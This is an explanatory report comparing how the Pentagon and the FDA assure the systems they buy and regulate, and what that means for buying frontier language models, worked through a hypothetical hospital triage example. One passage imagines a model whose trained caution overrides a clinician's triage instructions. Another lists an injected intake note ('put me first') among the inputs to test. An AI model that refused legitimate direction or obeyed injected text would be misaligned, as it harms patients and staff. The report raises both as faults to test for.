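# AI assurance in defense and medical procurement, and what carries over to buying frontier models

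## How the Pentagon, hospitals and model buyers decide what to buy

AI assurance means showing, with evidence, that an AI system will do what its users need at a risk they can accept. It matters most to organisations that buy AI, because they have to judge somebody else's product from the outside. Two parts of the US government have long dealt with that problem. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) tests the weapons and software it buys. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and for what purpose.

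Both systems developed around products that have a defined job and change slowly, such as fighter aircraft and pacemakers. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, fits neither system well. The company that made it usually runs it too, replaces it every few months, and sells it for no particular task. Organisations, including the Pentagon, are buying such models anyway.

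### From requirement to fielding at the Pentagon

A military system starts as a requirement, a written statement of a capability the forces need but lack. For about two decades, a council of senior officers validated requirements from the army, navy and air force through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Department of Defense's 2025 memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered the end of JCIDS and told the council to stop validating the services' own documents as far as the law allows. The services now largely control their own requirements, and the council's new task is to rank the joint force's main operational problems once a year. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the replacement of the old policy to 15 January 2026.

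At the contract stage, a program manager runs the purchase and a contracting officer signs for the government. A portfolio acquisition executive above them is responsible for a group of related programs. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 set out this new executive post, with wide powers over money and requirements and direct supervision of the specialists in contracting, engineering and testing. Congress put the post into law in section 1802 of the 2026 defense authorization act, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide to the act by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Air Force has named an executive for each of its 17 portfolios.

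The program also follows one of several acquisition pathways, each with its own reviews and paperwork. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists four that bear on testing: one for urgent needs, a "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding, one for major weapons, and one for software. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred one for all software development. He also made flexible commercial agreements, which fall outside much of ordinary procurement law, the default way to award the work.

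The Pentagon then puts the system through two kinds of testing, developmental and operational, which civilian buyers rarely distinguish. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers check throughout design whether the system meets its technical specification, first testing single components and later the whole system. In operational testing, government testers check whether typical users can carry out the mission with the system, under conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. For example, a radio that achieves the range in its contract may pass developmental testing but fail operational testing because a soldier in wet gloves can't change the channel.

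Each service has its own operational testers, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Two offices under the Secretary of Defense oversee testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets policy for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets policy for operational testing and for live-fire trials of how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. By law, every major program also needs DOT&E's approval for its operational test plan.

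The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional test sequence for aircraft. A system must pass developmental testing and then operational testing before the service can field it. If it fails the first, it returns to its engineers, and if it fails the second, it returns to developmental testing. The service declares "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and "full operational capability", sometimes years later, when the system can do everything the service bought it for. GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. The National Academies committee thought the sequence had served aircraft well for 70 years but fails for AI. A fielded model will meet conditions that its training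 data did not contain, so it needs continued testing, and often retraining, for as long as it is in use.

The value of operational testing depends on the testers' independence from the people who want the program to succeed, and that independence has weakened. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30. The number was back up to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The list of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left it because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the remaining staff had taken on programs in unfamiliar fields. The auditors found a higher risk of undetected faults, but no faulty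 system that had slipped through.

Hegseth argues for the change on the grounds that slow purchasing also harms troops, because their equipment arrives late. The department's strategy calls for fewer test managers and more people who run tests. That could work, but it is now hard to tell from the scope of the rules who is checking. The operational test instruction covers systems on every acquisition pathway, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, and AI-enabled autonomous systems have their own manual. But as of February 2026, DOT&E had 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts on its oversight list.

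### Device classes and the FDA's three routes

The FDA sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products like bandages and tongue depressors, most of which go on sale without FDA review of the individual product. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including powered wheelchairs and much of the software that helps doctors read scans. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm if they failed, such as pacemakers.

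A manufacturer whose device needs review has three main routes to market. The most common is the 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the predicate has been changed under a plan that the FDA authorised in advance, the new device is compared with the version before those changes, as officials explained in the FDA's public webinar *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

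By law, a device with no predicate goes into class III by default, even if its risk is modest. The De Novo route avoids this by letting the FDA review the device, place it in class I or II, and set the conditions that it and its successors must meet. The device can then serve as a predicate for others. Viz.AI's ContaCT, software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist, was authorized through De Novo in 2018, and later products of the same type could use the 510(k) route.

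Class III devices need premarket approval, the FDA's full review. The manufacturer must submit scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its stated use, because comparing it with an older product is not enough at this level.

On all three routes, the manufacturer applies and supplies the evidence. FDA reviewers examine that evidence closely but generally do not run their own trials.

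### Buying for oneself and regulating others

The word "approval" means different things in the two fields. The Pentagon approves systems that it buys for itself. It writes the requirement, pays for the system, tests it with its own people and bears the consequences. The FDA regulates sellers but doesn't buy their products, and hospitals then choose from the products it has allowed onto the market.

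The Pentagon knows its own missions and can insist on tests that resemble them, but it has also spent money on the product and wants it to work. The FDA, by contrast, has no stake in the sale, although it judges the use that the manufacturer declares and does not assess the particular hospital's patients or overworked night staff. The hospital still has to decide whether the product suits it, but a public body has already examined the central claim about what the product does.

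A company or civilian agency that buys a frontier model often has neither kind of help. An insurer or a county government has no operational test force, and a general-purpose model normally goes on sale without a regulator having found it safe and effective for a particular job. The buyer does have the developer's published test results, some public benchmark scores, and whatever its own staff can learn from a trial. That may be plenty for drafting letters, but it is much less than the Pentagon or a hospital would expect for anything that could hurt someone.

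### Three ways to buy a model

The most direct way to buy a frontier model is from its developer. The buyer pays for staff chat accounts, or for access to an interface that lets its own software send text to the model and receive replies. The model stays on computers the developer owns or rents, and the buyer never holds a copy.

Many organisations instead buy access to models through a large cloud provider that already stores their data. The provider offers several developers' models under a contract the buyer has probably already signed, within security controls the buyer's technical staff already know. This is convenient and helps keep sensitive data in one place, but it also puts another company between the buyer and the model's developer.

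The third way is to buy another firm's product with the model built in. For example, a hospital's medical records supplier might add a button that summarises a patient's file. The supplier chooses the model, writes the standing instructions sent to it with each request, and may later switch models. The hospital may not know which model it is using. But this kind of purchase is easier to test than a bare chat account, because the product has a defined job.

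These models have no specified job because the user sets the task, in ordinary language, with each request. Developers make this possible by training them on an enormous range of text and then training them to follow instructions. Someone who asked for help with a travel claim in the morning can ask the same model in the afternoon which of twelve patients looks sickest, without new software, a new contract or anyone's permission. A weapon has a requirement document and a medical device has a stated use, but nobody has to write anything down before using a model for a new task.

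### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon has bought frontier models in this general form. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for service members, civilian staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added Grok and a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be included, but the plan collapsed after Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted any lawful use.

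The additions opened ChatGPT and Grok to about 3 million people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The number who actually use the portal is less certain. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that 1.7 million people had used it, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI in the whole department when the administration took office. About half a million of them seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, also citing a senior official, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal, so at least one of the figures is imprecise or out of date. By either figure, the deployment is very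 large for a service less than a year old.

ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, which officials describe as mostly clerical. It joined the portal after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). All three models have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's top grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That grade covers how well a system protects information, so a model can clear it and still write bad summaries.

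By April 2026 staff had already built 100,000 agents on the portal, small assistants that carry out a task in several steps, and anyone is unlikely to write a requirements document for each one. Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks. When Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that models should be "fit for purpose", he was talking about the shortage of computing power and the price of running a model larger than the task needs.

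### One model, three jobs

Suppose a military hospital buys access to a general-purpose model through a cloud provider. The developer offers the model for general office work and makes no medical or military claims for it. The hospital falls under both older systems because it belongs to the Pentagon and buys its devices on the FDA-regulated market.

A hospital's doctors use a model to summarize a patient's notes on one page before an appointment. After a few weeks, the emergency department starts pasting in the details of everyone in the waiting room and asking it in what order to see them. Meanwhile, the officers who plan and track operations for a military commander use the same version of the model to rank incoming intelligence reports by how urgently someone should read them.

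To a developer, summarizing medical records, ordering patients for triage and ranking military reports are much the same job, because each turns a lot of text into a short text or an ordered list. But the mistakes differ in the harm they can do and in how easily people can catch them. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor who opens the full record can still catch it. If the triage order is wrong, a patient with sepsis may wait two hours, though a passing nurse might notice. If the ranking is wrong, the only report that mentions an ambush can end up at the bottom of a pile that nobody finishes, and the staff may never find out that they had it.

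## What each system means by assurance

Before a military hospital uses a language model to rank the patients in its emergency waiting room, its director would want some assurance that the ranking is sound. Definitions of assurance differ. For the White House, it means that an AI system has certain properties. A group of Pentagon specialists defines it as well-grounded confidence in a written claim, while the FDA looks at whether a device does patients more good than harm.

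### The four properties in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets AI policy for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Under its assurance pillar, these agencies must make sure that any AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates within law and policy. They must also test the AI and keep vendors from disabling or changing it without government approval.

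The memorandum defines all four words. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what the system does and take corrective action.

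If officers used a model to rank intelligence reports, a reliable one would put urgent reports near the top on a normal day. A robust one would still do so when an enemy flooded the network with false reports. The model would be steerable if it followed their commander's priorities, and controllable if the officers could notice that it was burying reports and stop it.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the government depends on technology it did not design and can't replicate, and is using contracts to gain leverage over vendors and testing to gain trust in their products. He approves of requiring both speed and safeguards.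 But he thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides what the government may lawfully do with a model, and he wants Congress to settle that and write the assurance rules into law.

Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House's rhetoric suggests. He welcomes the emphasis on keeping commanders accountable for how their people use AI, but he has doubts about implementation. He argues that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. He also asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

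Nguyen calls the memorandum's standard precise, though only as good as the means of verifying it. The standard seems less precise than that, because its definitions contain no thresholds. A model that found half the urgent reports in all circumstances would count as robust, since half is a level of performance. The sentence that orders testing also lists reliability and several security properties among the qualities to assure, but omits the other three words.

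The detail was supposed to come from other documents. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had until 3 September 2026 to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems. A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance was due by 3 October, as were standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. As of early December, none of the three appears to be public. White House officials had to review the strategy and the testing methods first, so they may exist in draft, and some of the methods may be classified. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. For now, a contracting officer who copied the assurance pillar into a contract would have no published test to go with it.

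### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical definition of assurance, as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. That confidence must hold throughout the system's life, but only while the system operates within a defined scope. Kapusta, Jin and their colleagues work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and two research organisations that support the government.

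Their method starts with a claim that somebody could dispute, such as "soldiers can change this radio's channel in the rain". The evidence might be a trial with forty soldiers in wet gloves. The argument connects the evidence to the claim by explaining why those soldiers and test conditions fairly represent the radio's future users and conditions. The claim, argument and evidence together make an assurance case. A large claim usually needs several smaller claims to support it, each with its own evidence.

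The work has three phases. In the first, the developers describe the need, the system and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. They write the claims and establish who will review the case and what evidence those reviewers will want. In the second, they test the system, fix the problems they find and test again, until the reviewers accept the top-level claim. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in use. The team monitors performance, tracks versions, and reassesses the system at regular intervals and after any major change.

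Kapusta and colleagues want a single case because separate offices can each approve their own part and miss a danger that falls between them. Security testers may look for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may miss that someone can send the robot the wrong way by feeding its sensors a doctored image.

The framework lets each program set its own criteria for performance and risk instead of fixing a pass mark. A system counts as assured once the relevant people have enough confidence and accept the assurance case. That is sensible for a department that buys both payroll software and drones, but people under pressure to field a system can accept a weak case. A later reader can at least see which claim had no evidence behind it.

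The framework draws on the military's own safety standard and on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, so its approach would look familiar to a device manufacturer. Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which covers the governance, development and assurance of AI throughout its life.

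### The assessment that Congress ordered

Unlike the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, which is a proposal, section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act is law. It orders the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models and then use it to assess every "major" AI system. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires standards for performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security, and lets the Pentagon reuse other agencies' assessments. Scrutiny of a model should depend on the risk of its final use, so a model used for triage would deserve more than one used for travel claims.

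A team led by the chief digital and AI officer must write the framework. The Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026 and must name lead organisations for particular fields by 1 January 2027. The framework is due by 1 June 2027 and the assessments by 1 January 2028. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon set up the team on time. The law requires a briefing to Congress after each step but no public announcement.

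Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so this timetable may be too slow. They also note that important terms are undefined, including the "use case-based risk" that is supposed to decide the level of scrutiny. Their most serious objection is that a major system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, among other conditions, which could exclude some of the most powerful systems because they may have only a few users. GenAI.mil easily passes that threshold, but a triage tool used by eighty emergency staff would not if the Pentagon counted it as a separate system.

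The office in charge had also filled only three of its 10 authorised posts for responsible AI as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Pentagon leaders also want speed. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, expects that the framework may put less emphasis on safety than the law's wording does. He cites the Pentagon's AI strategy, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Hegseth has named test and evaluation among the areas where the department is "blowing up" barriers. Hegseth may be right that some tests do more harm through delay than they prevent by catching failures, but a buyer can only tell which ones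 by looking at what each test is for.

### What the FDA must find

The FDA's standard for full review is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under 21 CFR 860.7, a device meets the safety requirement if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, and the effectiveness requirement if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Both judgments apply to the device's intended uses and conditions of use, with adequate directions and warnings.

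Both also need "valid scientific evidence". This ranges from well-controlled studies to well-documented case histories by qualified experts, but excludes isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinion. Nurses' favorable opinions of the triage tool after a month of use would therefore count for little. The standard doesn't require a device to help every patient or to be free of risk.

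In a 510(k), reviewers instead assess whether the new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Congress created the route in 1976, partly so that newcomers could compete with existing products without a full review, which those products had never undergone. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court described the process as focused on equivalence rather than safety. FDA rules forbid manufacturers from presenting 510(k) clearance as official approval of the device.

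The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a new device must still be at least as safe and effective as the older one, and the FDA can set special requirements for a whole type of class II device. But the comparison sets a low bar if the older device was weak. A company that only checks whether a model's new version matches the last one has the same problem if nobody properly tested the first version.

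Applied to the emergency department, the standards would count quite different results as success:

| Standard | The triage tool succeeds if |
|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | It orders patients soundly in normal and unusual conditions, follows the objectives it is given, and lets staff spot and correct its errors |
| Claims-based framework | The responsible people accept a written case, with evidence, that it does its job at a tolerable risk |
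| Section 1533 | It meets the Pentagon's standards for that level of risk, once they exist |
| FDA full review | Valid scientific evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its risks and that a significant portion of the target patients gain |
| FDA 510(k) | It has the same intended use as a product already on sale and is at least as safe and effective |

The same tool could pass one of these and fail another. Suppose an older product misses one septic patient in five. A model that misses one in six might be substantially equivalent to it, but a hospital whose own nurses miss one in ten should turn it down.

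### Compliance, accreditation and vendors' claims

Compliance, which means that a system follows the rules that apply to it, is narrower than assurance. Buyers often accept it instead because it comes as a finished document. The hospital could satisfy every privacy and purchasing rule and still have a tool that sends a septic patient to the back of the queue.

Security accreditation covers attackers, leaks and outages. In government it usually takes the form of an authorization to operate, in which a named official accepts in writing the security risk of running a system on a government network. NSPM-11 defines AI security separately from its four properties, and a companion, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), deals with the cybersecurity of national security systems. None of this covers the quality of a model's answers, and neither does the Impact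 Level 5 clearance on GenAI.mil.

The vendor chose the tests behind its safety claims and probably ran them without this hospital's instructions, patients or staff, though the claims may well be true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to run its own tests for particular missions instead of relying on vendors' evaluations. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government has begun a voluntary testing program for AI models, with the NSA in a key role, but that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

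All of these documents can go into an assurance case as evidence. The buyer still has to work out which claim each one supports.

### A small case for the triage tool

The hospital's top-level claim might be: "For adults who walk into this emergency department, the tool helps nurses see the sickest patients sooner, without unacceptable risk, for as long as we use it." The hospital would have to support at least five smaller claims to justify it.

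The first is that the order is usually right, and rarely wrong in a dangerous way. The hospital can test this on its own by running the model on past visits whose outcomes it knows and comparing the results with its nurses' decisions. The test needs many records. If one visit in a hundred involves sepsis, 2,000 visits contain about 20 cases. Even if the model misses none of them, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show a rate below 1 percent, the hospital would need about 300 cases without a miss, or about 30,000 visits.

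The next claim is that nurses will catch a bad order. The hospital can check this too, by putting wrong lists into a simulation and seeing who objects. It would be unwise to assume nurses will object, because a busy nurse may stop questioning a list that has been right all week.

The hospital can only partly support the third claim, that the tool copes with unusual conditions. Its staff can test the tool with missing blood pressures, notes in Spanish, or a patient who writes "put me first" on the intake form. They can't see what the developer trained the model on, so they have to guess where it is weak. The Air Force has the same difficulty. It complained in a GAO survey that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

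A fourth claim is that tomorrow's model will be the one the hospital tested. The developer and the cloud provider control which version runs, so the hospital needs their promise that the model will stay the same, and some way to check it. Repeating a fixed set of test cases every morning would reveal a large change, but perhaps not a small one that affects only rare kinds of patients.

The last claim is that patients' data stays protected. The hospital controls its own accounts and staff, but it can't inspect the provider's data centers, so for those it relies on the provider's records and an outside assessor.

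A cautious director could still approve a narrower use, in which nurses first set the order themselves and then check the model's list for patients they might have missed. A bad list would then do less harm, and the case would need less evidence. But the nurses would also save less time, and saving time was presumably why they started using the model.

### Whose objectives, and which conditions

NSPM-11 defines steerability in terms of "a given set of objectives" but doesn't specify who gives them. Nguyen interprets the objectives as the commander's intent. But developers also steer their models, by training them to refuse some requests and handle others with care. A model that keeps to those limits under pressure is following its developer's objectives, and a user who wants something else will find it hard to steer.

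This could matter even in a hospital. After an explosion, military doctors may first treat the patients whom quick care can save, and leave those with almost no chance of survival until later. A model trained to urge immediate care for anyone near death might keep moving the second group to the top of the list, even when instructed not to. The staff would call that a failure of steerability, but on an ordinary night the same training might protect patients from a tired clerk's careless instruction.

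GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in October that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires responsible AI to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. That tells vendors what the department wants, but it doesn't show that a model with fewer limits is safer for a particular job. An assurance case should state whose objectives the model must follow, and the buyer should test for refusals as it would for any other fault.

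The systems differ on robustness. The FDA judges a device under its intended conditions of use, so a device that works there and fails elsewhere can still meet the standard. Device manufacturers and developers under the claims-based framework must consider foreseeable misuse when they manage risk, but neither has to show that the product keeps performing outside its scope. NSPM-11 calls for more, which makes sense for equipment that an enemy will try to push beyond its limits.

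Nobody can test a system under every condition outside the intended ones, and a general-purpose model may have no stated intended conditions. The hospital would have to write down the normal conditions for triage and then choose some abnormal ones to test, such as a mass-casualty event or a night when the records system is down. For any other abnormal conditions, the nurses need a way to prioritize patients without the model.

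## Intended use: approving a product for a stated purpose

The hospital could separate normal from abnormal conditions only because it had already decided to use the model for triage. The FDA expects a manufacturer to decide what a device is for before applying. A device's intended use is the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it.

### How the FDA works out the intended use

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the text of the regulation 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. Regulators infer this intent from outward signs, including labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the product's design and how it is distributed. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's guide, also lists internal company documents and the well-known uses and abuses of a product.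 If a company labels its chatbot "for office work only" and then demonstrates it on sepsis cases at a medical conference, the label will do little to show that the chatbot isn't intended for medical use.

The indications for use are more specific, naming the disease or condition and the patients. For example, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, an insulin app, describes medication management for adults with type 2 diabetes. The app gives patients insulin instructions from a plan their own clinician has set. It is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

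A manufacturer that makes a major change to a device's intended use needs a new 510(k), even if the FDA has authorised other changes in advance, as the FDA told UpDoc in its clearance letter. If no device already on sale has the new use, the manufacturer needs De Novo or full review instead. Clinicians may still use a device for other purposes on their own judgment, and the manufacturer's knowledge that they do so does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

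As worded, however, that protection covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and a general-purpose model is usually neither. If a developer knows that hospitals use its model for triage, that knowledge could therefore, in principle, count as evidence of a medical purpose. The FDA has not pursued this argument, and commercial chatbots remain outside its oversight, according to MedTech Dive. After OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, McCarty (2026) suggested in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use of the product could bring the company under FDA rules.

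Companies can also choose their claims to stay outside FDA regulation. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

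If a distributor intends a product for a different use than its supplier did, the regulation does require the distributor to provide labeling for the new use. So a medical records company that uses another company's model to build a button for identifying the sickest patients can't rely on the model developer's modest claims. But a nurse who types the same question into a chat window isn't selling anything, and it is hard to say whose intent the FDA would examine.

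### Four criteria for exempt decision support

Some medical software is not legally a device at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain programs that advise clinicians, a change that Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. This guidance isn't binding, and the current version dates from 29 January 2026. To qualify, the manufacturer must intend software that meets all four of these criteria:

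1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

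Small differences in what software analyzes or whom it advises can determine whether it is exempt. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyzes those readings remains a device. Software that advises patients or their carers also remains a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

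Software that gives one specific answer instead of a set of options fails the criterion on recommendations. But in January the FDA said it would not enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that two uses of language models in radiology had benefited from a reversal of the 2022 position. However, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, found no fundamental deregulatory shift, because most of the older policy survives.

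The criterion on independent review would be hard to meet for anyone building on a frontier model. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they relied on, and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. A hospital could add those flags, but it can't describe training data it has never seen.

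Urgency rules out the exemption. In the FDA's view, a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which leads people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. The two medical jobs in the hospital example therefore come out differently:

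| Criterion | Summary before an appointment | Waiting-room ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it if the model reads only notes, reports and single results | Meets it with one set of vital signs, but not with a series of hourly readings |
| Medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| Recommendations to a professional | Probably meets it, since the FDA lists patient summaries as an example | Doubtful, because a single ranked order can direct the nurse's judgment |
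| Independent review | Can meet it if the doctor has the record, the time and an explanation of the software | Fails it, because the decision is urgent |

The FDA's examples support the result for triage. Software that detects possible sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm is a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke center. The exemption for the summary means that the FDA will not examine the software, so the exemption is no evidence of quality and leaves the hospital with more checking to do.

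### The requirement and the concept of operations

The Pentagon states the purpose of what it buys in several documents. The requirement often sets a minimum level of performance and a higher level that the service would prefer. A concept of operations describes who will use the system, what other equipment they will use with it, and what they will do with its output. The operating conditions might include heat, dust, jamming or a broken network connection. Operational testers need all of this to design a realistic trial.

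Suppose 500 intelligence reports reach the commander's staff each day, a model ranks them, and the officers have time to read 50. The requirement could be that at least 95 percent of reports warning of an imminent attack appear in the top 50. If the staff later shrinks and reads only the top 20, the same model with the same ranking could fail badly. The concept of operations has changed, so the old test no longer covers how the staff uses the model.

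The military version gives the buyer more control than the FDA's. A service can rewrite its own requirement, while a manufacturer needs a new FDA decision for a major change of use. The weakness is that a service can also buy without writing much down. Permission for "any lawful use", which the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, sets legal limits on what the department may do with a model but doesn't specify anything a tester could measure.

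### Which language-model devices has the FDA authorised?

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices at its first meeting, in November 2024. The FDA's executive summary on these devices was for discussion and proposed no policy. The panel met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, including those that use generative AI.

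Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts at the second meeting wanted the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription products with clinical oversight, and to draw a clearer boundary between medical devices and wellness products. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the panel that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Such a chatbot makes its own medical claims in conversation, but the intended-use rule was written with labels and sales staff in mind.

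In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no expectations for manufacturers. It describes two dimensions of risk: what the software does and what happens if someone relies on an error (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, counted hundreds of submissions, and the FDA has yet to issue the policy.

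The FDA may already have authorised a device built on a large language model, depending on whether UpDoc's product counts as one. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Some weeks later, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI.

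The public record helps explain the disagreement. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as a drug-dose calculator, based on a comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin product. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or manual entry, and software computes the instruction from the clinician's settings. The decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

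Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a language model that handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose. The consultancy Innolitics drew a similar conclusion from the company's patents in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), though in June it was unsure whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one. Perhaps the department doesn't count a device as generative when the reviewed calculation is fixed. Neither side seems to have explained the difference publicly.

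As of early December 2026, the FDA has cleared one product that reportedly uses language models to talk to patients about insulin, within limits set by their clinicians. No public record shows an authorised device in which a large language model makes the clinical judgment or handles emergency triage.

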